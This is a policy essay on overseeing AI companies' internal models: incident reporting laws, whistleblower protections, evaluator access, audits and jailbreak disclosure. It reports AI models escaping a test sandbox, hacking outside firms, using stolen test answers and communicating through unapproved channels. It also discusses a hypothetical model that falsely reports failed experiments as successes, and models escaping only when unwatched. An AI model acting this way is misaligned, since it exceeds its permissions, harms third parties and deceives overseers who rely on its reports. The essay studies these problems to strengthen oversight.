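Regulators have trouble checking a company's account because the state laws require summaries rather than the test results behind them. Anthropic's private risk report gave a figure of 1.97, which the public version reported as "less than 2", and a summary for a regulator could omit the same detail. Internal models also produce almost none of the other evidence that released models do, such as users' complaints and outside research. Officials can't ask about a system they don't know exists, and New York's register will identify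 which companies to ask but not which models those companies are running.

Other industries give regulators much more. Kwon and Casper point to nuclear power stations, where American inspectors work on site, and to drug companies, which must submit trial plans before testing a drug on people.

One remedy is to require a company to report a model once it relies on the model for important work, gives it access to sensitive systems or runs it with fewer safeguards than a released model has. These triggers fit the risk well, but regulators would again depend on the company to tell them. Regulators could instead require a report once the company has used a set amount of computing power to run the model. That is easier to verify, but how heavily a model is used doesn't always match how dangerous it is. A regulator could combine the two by requiring a short notice at the computing threshold and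 a full report if the model was doing AI research.

The case for California's approach is that nobody yet knows enough to write detailed rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. In its account, companies design their own safeguards because they have the expertise, and the government checks their claims. However, Kwon and Casper found no independent means of verification in the law. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues themselves want California to build up its capacity to evaluate models, obtain fuller information on serious incidents and respond to the possibility of recursive self-improvement.

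### Why the July 2026 incident triggered no mandatory report

During internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-weight models. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company linked its models to the breach on 20 July and disclosed this the next day. OpenAI published a full technical report on 26 August, the same day that METR and Redwood Research released the results of an outside inquiry.

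OpenAI made these disclosures voluntarily. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. New York's law was not yet in force, though it would probably have made no difference. Both laws and Illinois's newer SB 315 define a "critical safety incident" the same way. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compared that definition with what was publicly known in July.

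| What a company must report | Whether the July incident qualified |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, and this causes death or injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm | No, because the harm was far too small |
| The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
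| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to produce such behaviour | Arguable, but probably not |

The rule on deception came closest to applying. The models got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, which might count as deceiving the company. But they might only have been using every means available, and in July outsiders did not know whether the models had tried to hide their actions. The test measured the ability to carry out cyberattacks in a closed environment, so it was arguably not designed to produce an attack on a real company. The hardest requirement to meet was an increase in catastrophic risk, because a break-in with limited damage falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

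Arnold and Llerena object that a company has to settle these questions before it knows whether to report, although officials need the report to settle them. They would require a report when an event reveals something new about the risks, such as an unexpected ability or a security failure. A model's deception or escape would be enough, but the duty to report would not depend on proving either.

The definition has other odd results. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the most capable model in the world, SB 53 would require a report only if somebody was hurt. The false reports at Company A might not qualify either. The company found them through tests, and the exception would apply if it had designed those tests to provoke deception. If the model also gave false reports during ordinary work, the company would still have to decide whether they showed a materially higher risk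 of catastrophe.

Even a mandatory report could have been very short. SB 53 requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief description and whether internal use was involved. The company doesn't have to explain how well it had isolated the models, what instructions they had or how long it took to notice the event. OpenAI's August account covered much of this, in far more detail than the law would have required. Voluntary disclosure worked fairly well in this case, but only after Hugging Face had made the breach public. A company whose models damaged only its own systems would face much less pressure to disclose anything.

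A rule requiring companies to report near misses could have helped earlier. OpenAI says that in late May, about eight weeks before its public statement, one of its teams noticed models communicating through an unapproved channel and using the internet when they should not have. Nobody outside the company had been harmed yet, so none of the state laws' harm-based categories could have applied.

Aviation offers a possible model for disclosure. American pilots can report near misses confidentially to NASA, which cannot punish them, instead of to the aviation regulator. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine safety-critical industries and treats as important whether reports go to a regulator or to a body without regulatory powers. It also considers combining mandatory reports above a threshold with voluntary reports below it. Voluntary reports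 to a body without regulatory powers would suit AI companies reasonably well, because staff may be more willing to describe a small failure if the report can't lead to a fine. But there are far fewer AI developers than pilots, so removing a company's name from a report might not conceal its identity.

More reporting also takes time from the people trying to contain the problem. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies give a simple notice at first and a full account once the danger has passed, and that officials have the power to investigate if the account is inadequate. Arnold, who works at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), went further after the incident and called voluntary reports insufficient in a LawAI statement.

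OpenAI now wants a stronger law too, and in August it asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards", Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company had opposed the law before it passed, Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks California should have adopted his broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

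### Two federal bills

The US government briefly had its own source of information about unreleased models. In January 2024 it used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives it emergency powers over industry, to collect information privately from AI developers. That September it proposed a permanent reporting rule but never completed it, according to Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*

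The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would apply much of California's approach nationally. Developers would have to publish a framework explaining how they review risk assessments when deciding whether to use a model internally. They would also have to send the Department of Commerce regular confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

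This would give the information to a government better placed to act on it. A state emergency office has little authority over national security, and SB 53 doesn't include internal-use summaries among the documents it expressly allows officials to pass to the federal government. But Commerce would still receive summaries, so the federal bill's reporting rules alone would not solve the problem of checking them.

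The number of incident reports could also mislead. *Congress moves at tech pace: the FRONTIER Act*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, observes that reports of escapes would become rarer if training taught models not to escape, but also if it taught them to try only when nobody was watching. A regulator would need to know how well a company monitored its models before treating fewer reports as good news.

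The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, addresses self-improvement more directly. It would require companies to report any internal model that has shown, "when unprompted", that it can automate AI research or speed it up substantially, even if the model has done no harm.

The word "unprompted" could greatly weaken this rule. Company A's researchers tell its model to do research, so the company might argue that the model has never done research unprompted. If the word meant only that nobody had guided the model through each step, the rule would cover far more of what the leading companies now do. The bill would work better if it required a report whenever a model could do the research, whether or not anyone had told it to.

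Both proposals were still bills when Fist and colleagues described them in August 2026. If Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Until a federal law passes, the government depends mainly on state laws and on what companies choose to share, including in the White House's voluntary pre-release reviews.

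### What to tell the public and what to tell a regulator

Fist and colleagues, at the think tank the Institute for Progress, divide the useful information into five categories:

- general AI capabilities and the science behind them, such as how much improvement comes from more computing power;
- models' ability to do AI research, from writing code to setting a research agenda;
- each company's use of AI in research, including staffing, computing power and how often people check the work;
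- how the company manages the risks, and any incidents;
- the documents that describe how the company wants its models to behave.

They favour making most of this public, but would legally require companies to disclose only risk management, incidents and the documents on model behaviour. Companies would share the rest voluntarily. They argue that the leading American and Chinese companies already know most of the general science, so publishing it would not change who is ahead. They make an exception for new breakthroughs that foreign rivals lack.

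Toner and colleagues' workshop focused on signs of how fast automation is progressing. It rated some as valuable and fairly easy to collect, including the length of the tasks models can complete, measurements of research progress and researchers' own impressions. Participants disagreed about how much to make compulsory. Some who had worked in government said that companies already shared information with officials informally, and that a strict legal duty might lead them to let their lawyers decide what to share. A fixed list of measurements could also become outdated. But a company that shares information voluntarily can choose figures that help it attract investors.

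Other proposals focus more on whether a particular model is safe to use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), sorts the information into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance, and weighs the benefits and risks of disclosing each. The guide by Maheshwari and colleagues, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, offers a single report format that would meet the requirements of California, New York and the EU. A company would write a report whenever it started using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would have to argue that using the model was safe.

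A regulator needs both kinds of information. The share of research that AI systems do can show that a company is approaching recursive self-improvement, but not whether its safeguards work. Even a convincing report on one model's safeguards may not show that the company is replacing that model every month.

The proposals agree that some details should go only to officials. Toner and colleagues suggest two tiers, with general information for the public and more sensitive information for the government. Maheshwari and colleagues would keep signs of insider threats (employees who might steal or misuse a model) mainly for regulators. Applying the same reasoning to the other items gives roughly this division:

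| Information | Who should get it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for internal use, and who can stop it | Public | Critics can judge the rules, and rivals gain almost nothing |
| Intended behaviour of models | Public | Outsiders can compare it with what the models do |
| Broad figures on how much research AI does | Public | Voters and governments need time to prepare |
| Main conclusions of a risk assessment, and its weaknesses | Public | Outside experts can challenge the argument |
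| Incidents, after the company has fixed the flaw | Public | Other companies can avoid the same failure |
| Full test results and records of the model's work | Regulator | Needed to check the summary, but may reveal methods or dangerous abilities |
| Exact lead of the best internal model over released ones | Regulator first, public later | Shows how much outsiders are missing, but may make rivals hurry |
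| Detailed use of computing power, and sources of improvement | Regulator | Could show rivals which methods work |
| Security arrangements, insider threats and unfixed flaws | Regulator | Could help a thief or an attacker |

Progress figures are the hardest disclosures to decide on. Fist and colleagues would publish each company's activities in some detail because they think the public interest outweighs the commercial cost. They give less attention to the possibility that a rival who learns it is close behind will cut corners, as in the race models. Publishing broad figures is a reasonable compromise. For example, when OpenAI said that its agents did 3.1 days of work for each day of human labour, the public learned how far automation had gone but not how to copy it.

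A company could still label embarrassing information as sensitive. SB 53 allows companies to remove trade secrets and details that could endanger security from the documents they publish. A company must describe what it has removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. But the law sets up no routine check of these reasons. If a regulator read the full version of even a few documents each year, companies would have less incentive to hide bad news by labeling it sensitive.

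### Whistleblowing when a company stays silent

If a company doesn't report a danger, outsiders may learn of it only from an employee. That employee may have signed an agreement not to talk, and may lose their job or a great deal of money for disclosing the danger.

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, refused to sign and expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares. OpenAI then released former employees from the promise not to criticise it.

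The next month, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced AI". They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers that worried them involved nothing illegal. A company that let an untrustworthy model build its successor, for example, might not be breaking any law.

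SB 53 partly closes this gap by protecting employees who report a danger even if the company has broken no law. They must have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk from the company's activities poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. They can tell California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. A company may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to prevent it.

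If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure probably contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and tell the person who made a report each month what they have done about it. They must share these reports with their directors and senior officers every quarter, but not with anyone accused in the report.

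The whistleblower protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The Assembly committee's list shows that legislators removed contractors altogether.

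At Company A, a member of the team that monitors the model would probably qualify for SB 53's special protections, but a research engineer who noticed the false reports while running experiments might not. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the engineer for reporting a violation of SB 53, but not necessarily for reporting a danger that broke no law. SB 53's special protections also don't cover disclosures to journalists or outside safety researchers. They apply to employees and don't mention people who have left, although the 2024 dispute was about exit agreements.

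New York's RAISE Act has no equivalent protections. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would strengthen protection nationwide for people who report security vulnerabilities in AI, legal violations, or dangers to public safety, public health or national security. A report would not have to involve a risk of 50 deaths to qualify. Like the two newer bills, it was still pending in August 2026 and will lapse at the end of the congressional term unless Congress passes it.

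Legal protection also doesn't help when employees don't recognise the danger. As AI agents take over more research, fewer people will see the details of any experiment. A company that had automated most of its research might have only a few employees who knew enough to report a problem, and it could easily guess which of them had reported it.

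## How much access outside investigators get

A whistleblower can report only what they happen to know. Outside investigators with access to a company's systems and records could search for flaws deliberately and study secret material without publishing it, but most get access only if the company agrees. In a *Fortune* commentary on the July 2026 hacking incidents, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that the public knows about the incidents only because the companies voluntarily disclosed them, and that no independent institution would otherwise have found out. Hugging Face did announce its own breach, but a flaw that harms nobody outside the company would leave no outside victim to report it.

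### From black-box to white-box access

With black-box access, a tester can send a model questions and instructions and read its replies, but can't see how the model produced them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists several additions that make such access more useful. A company can show the tester the model's reasoning text, supply versions saved at earlier points in training, switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, or provide a version that never learned to refuse them.

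At Company A, a black-box tester could ask the model to write up failed experiments, then count the false reports. Testing the versions before and after retraining would show whether the count had fallen, and the reasoning text might show that the model had recognised the test. But nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible instructions, so the tester may never find the ones that cause the behaviour. Black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model behave differently.

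Grey-box access also lets investigators see some of the numbers behind a model's output. A language model writes a small piece of text at a time, and calculates a probability for every piece that could come next. Suppose that after a failed experiment, Company A's model writes "succeeded" once in 10,000 times. A tester who sees only finished reports would need about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding a false one. With access to the probabilities, the tester could read the 1-in-10,000 figure from a single report, but only for that exact wording.

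A grey-box tester can also train the model further on chosen examples. If a few examples brought the false reports back, this would suggest that Company A's retraining had hidden the tendency rather than removed it.

White-box access lets the tester see the model's whole calculation and change its activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The tester can also use gradients, which measure how a small change in one number would affect the result, to search methodically for an input that causes a failure. The tester might also find a pattern of activations that appears when the model states something false. The company doesn't have to hand over the weights, because the tester can send commands to a model that stays on the company's own computers.

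Charnock and colleagues combine access to the model with information about it and time to test it, and define three access levels:

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Black-box, with reasoning text, earlier versions and filters switched off | Grey-box, with output probabilities and further training | White-box, with activations, gradients and any kind of further training |
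| Information | Topics in the training data, built-in instructions, safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | Also detailed test methods and settings | Also full internal test reports and the make-up of the training data |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| Suitable for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Models whose release depends on the results |

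The levels are an attempt to interpret the EU's code of practice, which requires "appropriate" access for outside testers but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues regard AL1 as the minimum under the code and think companies could already offer AL2. When they wrote in January 2026, outside testers were getting much less access than this. Testers had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model. The paper relies on public information, so it could have missed private arrangements.

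Even 20 working days could be too slow for self-improving AI. If a new generation of models arrived every four weeks, as in OpenAI's example, the testers would finish evaluating one model just as its successor appeared.

### What an audit can rule out

Testing one model thoroughly may reveal little about the company that built it. A company could give auditors full access to the model it sells while using a more capable one, with wider permissions and fewer safeguards, to develop the successor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this "portfolio blindness". It recommends that auditors examine the company as a whole, including its computers and how it makes decisions. It also proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

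| Level | Length | What the auditors could still miss | Estimated cost | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already possible |
| AAL-2 | Months | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | First half of 2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
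| AAL-4 | Continuous | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors test a single system through black-box access and take most of the company's statements on trust. AAL-2 adds grey-box access, internal documents and interviews, so auditors can repeat some of the company's tests and check whether staff follow the written rules. At AAL-3, they can examine any model, process or decision. AAL-4 adds unannounced inspections, tamper-evident records and several teams working independently of one another. The costs are rough guesses, and the dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assumed that large investments would begin soon.

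Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies. An auditor at either level would catch careless testing and broken promises but could not rule out that a company was secretly training a successor. A ban on early self-improvement therefore needs at least AAL-3, where auditors track computing power. If Company A has 100,000 chips, they can do 72 million chip-hours of work in a 30-day month. If its records account for only 60 million, the auditors can ask what the chips were doing for the other 12 million.

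### Whether data and computing power can replace access

Companies are more willing to give auditors extra time on an ordinary version of a model than to give them deeper access, so it would help if extra testing could make up for shallow access. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) used simulated audits to test whether it can. In place of a human auditor they used a probe, a small neural network that learns to make one kind of judgement about another model. They varied the size of the probe, how many of the model's answers it had, and how many of the model's layers (the successive stages of its calculation) it could see.

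One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The gap can range from 0 to 1. The researchers trained 1,650 small models on artificial data and gave the probe between 4 and 100 answers at a time. With a reasonably large probe, more answers cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is to be expected, because a fairness gap is a property of the model's answers, which the auditor can already see.

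Another task was to catch a dishonest developer. The probe received a question and the answer the developer reported, and had to detect whether the model had given that answer to a different question. This time the researchers used 1,500 small models and chose false answers that would be hard to spot. They measured how often the probe rated a random false answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.50 and perfect detection scores 1.

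With only the answers, the probe scored about 0.50 however much data or computing power it had. Adding the raw number behind each answer raised the average score by 0.08, adding the last layer raised it by another 0.06, and adding the first layer raised it by another 0.05, to about 0.69. A developer can easily change a yes to a no, but supplying internal calculations that fit the question is harder.

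The last task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models, which had between 24 billion and 72 billion weights each. The researchers used existing transcripts in which a model had answered true-or-false questions, sometimes under instructions to deceive. They scored the probe in the same way as before. The average results were roughly:

| Transcripts | No internal layers | One internal layer |
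|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Thirty times as much data almost made up for the missing layer. Each further layer added 0.01 or less to the probe's score, so an auditor might need only a little internal access for this task. With all 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times as large added at most 0.035. But the results varied by model, so a rule about access that suited one could be wrong for another. From the text of the replies alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model, where more data could fully replace internal access.

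The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new ones. When the probes had access to internal layers, extra data usually made performance on new lies slightly worse, probably because the probes learned the peculiarities of one kind of lie.

This matters for Company A, whose model gave false reports without being told to deceive. An auditor could train a probe on the company's records of those reports, but if retraining changed how the model misreports, the probe might miss the new false reports. Unlike Goyal and colleagues, the auditor also wouldn't know in advance which replies were lies.

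There are other reasons not to treat these figures as exact trade-offs. The models in the fairness and manipulation tasks took only five numbers as input, so one of their layers is hardly comparable to a layer of a frontier model. Many of the results are the best of 64 runs, so an auditor with one attempt would probably do worse, though a cleverer method might do better with the same resources. The experiments also didn't test access to weights or training data. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which a team with both found a language model's hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model failed.

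The experiments do support the claim that the access an auditor needs depends on what the auditor is looking for. A regulator that wants to know how often a model makes a certain mistake could ask for more queries without seeing the model's internals. More queries may not help if the auditor suspects that the company or the model is deceiving it. Charnock and colleagues likewise think some backdoors would stay very hard to find without white-box access, even for a tester who had all the training data.

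### Why companies limit access, and what would reassure them

Some of the companies' fears have a solid technical basis. Researchers have used output probabilities to work out details of a closed model's size and design, which are trade secrets. Even ordinary black-box access lets people extract parts of the training data, which can include personal information, or collect answers for distillation. A version of a model that never refuses could help a malicious tester carry out a cyberattack, and a list of weaknesses in a company's filters would be valuable to anyone who stole it. Evaluators who work for several companies might also unintentionally pass knowledge between them. Supervising outside access takes time from staff who are usually busy preparing a release.

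Keeping the weights on the company's computers makes them harder to steal, and by logging every request, the company could tell if a tester was gathering enough text to train a copy. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer where a test can run without the tester seeing the model's weights or the company seeing the test questions. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

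Companies in other industries already show outsiders their secrets under strict conditions. Before a merger, for example, a "clean team" may study both firms' confidential data but stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. AI companies could also use guarded reading rooms, accounts that expire, and contracts that hold evaluators liable for leaks. Charnock and colleagues conclude that such measures can probably deal with most of the risk.

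Confidentiality agreements may not be enough to protect methods of self-improvement. An accountant can't build a better bank from having seen another bank's books, but an evaluator who has learned how to train a model with a quarter of the computing power could use the method in their next job. The company could penalize the evaluator for breaking the agreement, but it couldn't make the method secret again. It therefore makes sense to show such a method to very few people. Company A could let one member of the audit team study its training method and tell the others only whether it might have caused the false reports. The rest of the team could work from the failure records.

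### The terms of the inquiry at OpenAI

The most prominent outside investigation so far, described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), followed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had planned on two, but OpenAI invited them back twice to look at more data. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the records.

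The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI added. These covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions or worked together, and whether the test contributed. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned fixes were adequate.

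The investigators couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for records. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts it had selected. After they pointed out gaps, it supplied a broader set of almost 1,200, and they revised and expanded their report.

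This arrangement doesn't fit neatly into any of the three access levels, because the investigators had no access to the main model but could read its unedited reasoning in great detail. Such records are probably the best evidence of what happened, but the investigators would have needed access to the model to find out whether it would do it again in other circumstances.

OpenAI let the investigators describe the general scope and terms of their work, but could remove any other non-public information from the report. Critics want outside investigators to have powers closer to those of air-crash investigators. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can enter a crash site, demand records and decide for itself what to examine. Airlines and manufacturers supply experts, but they cannot restrict the questions or edit the conclusions. The law does limit what the board can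 publish. For instance, it cannot release cockpit voice recordings, although it publishes a transcript of the relevant parts, and it faces limits on what it can reveal about trade secrets. But the board applies these limits itself, whereas OpenAI, the company under investigation, decided what to remove from the report.

The investigators had few complaints about the redactions. They state at the start of their report that, except where noted, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". One restriction they noted was a limit of thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so they had to paraphrase others.

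The statement is good evidence that the published conclusions match what the investigators saw. It doesn't answer the critics' objection, because a company that can rule out a question in advance doesn't need to redact the answer. METR stands by its conclusions, but it also acknowledges that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction. Investigators with a legal right of entry would not have that worry.

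### Who controls what investigators publish

According to Brundage and colleagues, companies usually give outside evaluators access under confidential contracts that they negotiate separately with each one. A company can influence when the testing happens, what it covers and what gets published, and some companies don't name the testers. A reader who sees a favourable result therefore can't tell whether less favourable ones stayed private.

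An evaluator who has read the full version of a document can at least tell the public whether the redactions are reasonable. In March 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). METR had read the unredacted report, and it commented on what Anthropic had removed from the public version.

This works only for evidence that the company put in the report to begin with. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reviews the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated AI research. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any particular redactions, but the section relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic had only summarised. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out the underlying evidence.

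In September 2026, Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. But both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that findings could reveal trade secrets. Another person told Reuters that the information a company most wants to protect can be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

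*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises the Reuters report: Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. Firms that are new to its models still need its approval for their reports until they know the models better. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports and said evaluators could tell readers when it had cut a lot.

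Anthropic's exception gives the least freedom to newcomers, who are also in the weakest position to object. OpenAI's rule is better, but a reader who knows that a cut was large still doesn't know whether it mattered. Evaluators should also be free to say whether the missing material would change a reader's view of the risk, as METR and Redwood did in August. A rival would learn almost nothing from that. Stronger terms already exist. Stan describes a contract, seen by Reuters, that says the laboratories using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent.

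The companies and evaluators were also discussing two precautions against leaks, one of which was to have company employees watch evaluators at work. By contrast, Brundage and colleagues recommend a test environment that the company can't observe or influence, because a company that knows the test questions can train its next model to pass.

Another proposal was to stop evaluators from working inside two companies at the same time, which would make it harder to carry secrets between rivals. If the ban applied to whole firms, however, an evaluator could end up depending on a single client. Rules for financial auditors often treat a client as a possible threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. With so few frontier developers, AI evaluators might struggle to stay below that threshold even without a ban.

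Some evaluators have since started work. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees office space, company equipment and the use of internal tools. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but points out that the agreements provide less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. METR has agreements with both companies, so apparently neither has banned whole firms from working for a rival.

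Even if evaluators had employee-level access, the companies would still choose them. Brundage and colleagues note that this has caused repeated problems in other industries, where auditors had reason to fear losing the next contract if they wrote a critical report. They want the field to find another way of paying auditors before it grows much larger. They would also give the full audit report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and a summary to the public. A regulator with both versions could check whether the summary was fair.

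### Anthropic's refusal to submit a model in Britain

A company can avoid these disputes by denying evaluators access. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK AI Security Institute for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The decision raised fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review frontier models.

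The institute previously had better access than most outsiders. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic had given it and its American counterpart several versions of their safeguards and explained how they worked, so that both could look for weaknesses. Two teams with different methods are likely to find more flaws than one team would, although another government's review might find the same ones. The Trump administration has also refused to publish the framework for its own reviews, though organisations on the left and right have asked for it. Until the framework is released, people outside the government can't judge whether the American tests adequately replace the British ones.

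Britain's experience shows that a company's past cooperation guarantees little. A legal duty would be more dependable, and Goyal and colleagues note that the FRONTIER Act proposes audit requirements for frontier developers in the United States. Any such law would also need to set a minimum level of access. Otherwise a company could comply by giving a friendly auditor a few weeks of black-box testing on a model it had already replaced.

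## Reporting flaws without spreading them

Outside researchers can test the models an AI company sells without having an agreement with the company. If they report a serious flaw only to the company, it may ignore the flaw, but if they tell everyone, attackers can use the flaw before anyone has fixed it. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which researchers report the flaw privately to those who can fix it and publish it later, on agreed terms.

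### How the practice works in software

Suppose a researcher discovers that a web browser lets a malicious page read saved passwords. The researcher tests this on their own passwords, stops once the flaw is clear, and sends the browser's maker a private report with instructions for repeating the test. The maker repeats the test to confirm the flaw, decides how urgent it is, then writes a fix and sends it to users. The researcher publishes the details once the fix is out or an agreed period has ended. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual period as 90 days.

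When a flaw affects several companies' products, a coordinator can contact them all and arrange a common disclosure date. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done this since 1988. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, point out that using a coordinator prevents any single company from suppressing a finding indefinitely. They describe coordinated disclosure as a compromise that researchers and software companies reached only after a long struggle, in which some companies threatened or sued people who found flaws in their products.

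The deadline matters because a company that can keep a flaw secret has little reason to hurry. Repairs cost money, and announcing one means admitting a mistake. Meanwhile, criminals may find the same flaw, and users who don't know about it can't protect themselves. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Arora and colleagues (2010) that disclosure made software companies release repairs much sooner. But if the deadline is too short, the researcher will publish before a repair exists, so the researcher and the company may agree to extend it when the company is clearly making progress.

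### What changes when the flaw is in an AI model

Models trained on similar data or built in similar ways often share flaws, so an attack on one company's model may work on several others. A researcher who wants to warn all the affected companies has to contact each one, because there is little evidence that AI developers pass reports to their competitors. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms.

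Repairs are also less certain. A software company can often find and correct the faulty line of code, but a model's misbehaviour doesn't come from a line of code that someone wrote. The developer usually has to train the model further or add a filter, and either may stop the reported examples but not close variants. Google says that fixing jailbreaks, techniques for getting round a model's safeguards, takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Even if a developer blocks every known class, others may exist. The developer of an open-weight model also can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

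A browser flaw usually shows up in every test, but a model may misbehave only occasionally. If a model reports 3% of failed experiments as successes, a company that checks 20 failed experiments has a 54% chance of seeing no false reports, and may wrongly dismiss the researcher's finding. With 100 failed experiments, that chance falls to about 5%. For the same reason, a few clean tests after a repair prove very little. The researcher therefore has to report how many times they tried, how often the model misbehaved, and the exact version and settings. A company can change a model without telling users, and the behaviour may then be impossible to reproduce.

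### Protecting the people who look

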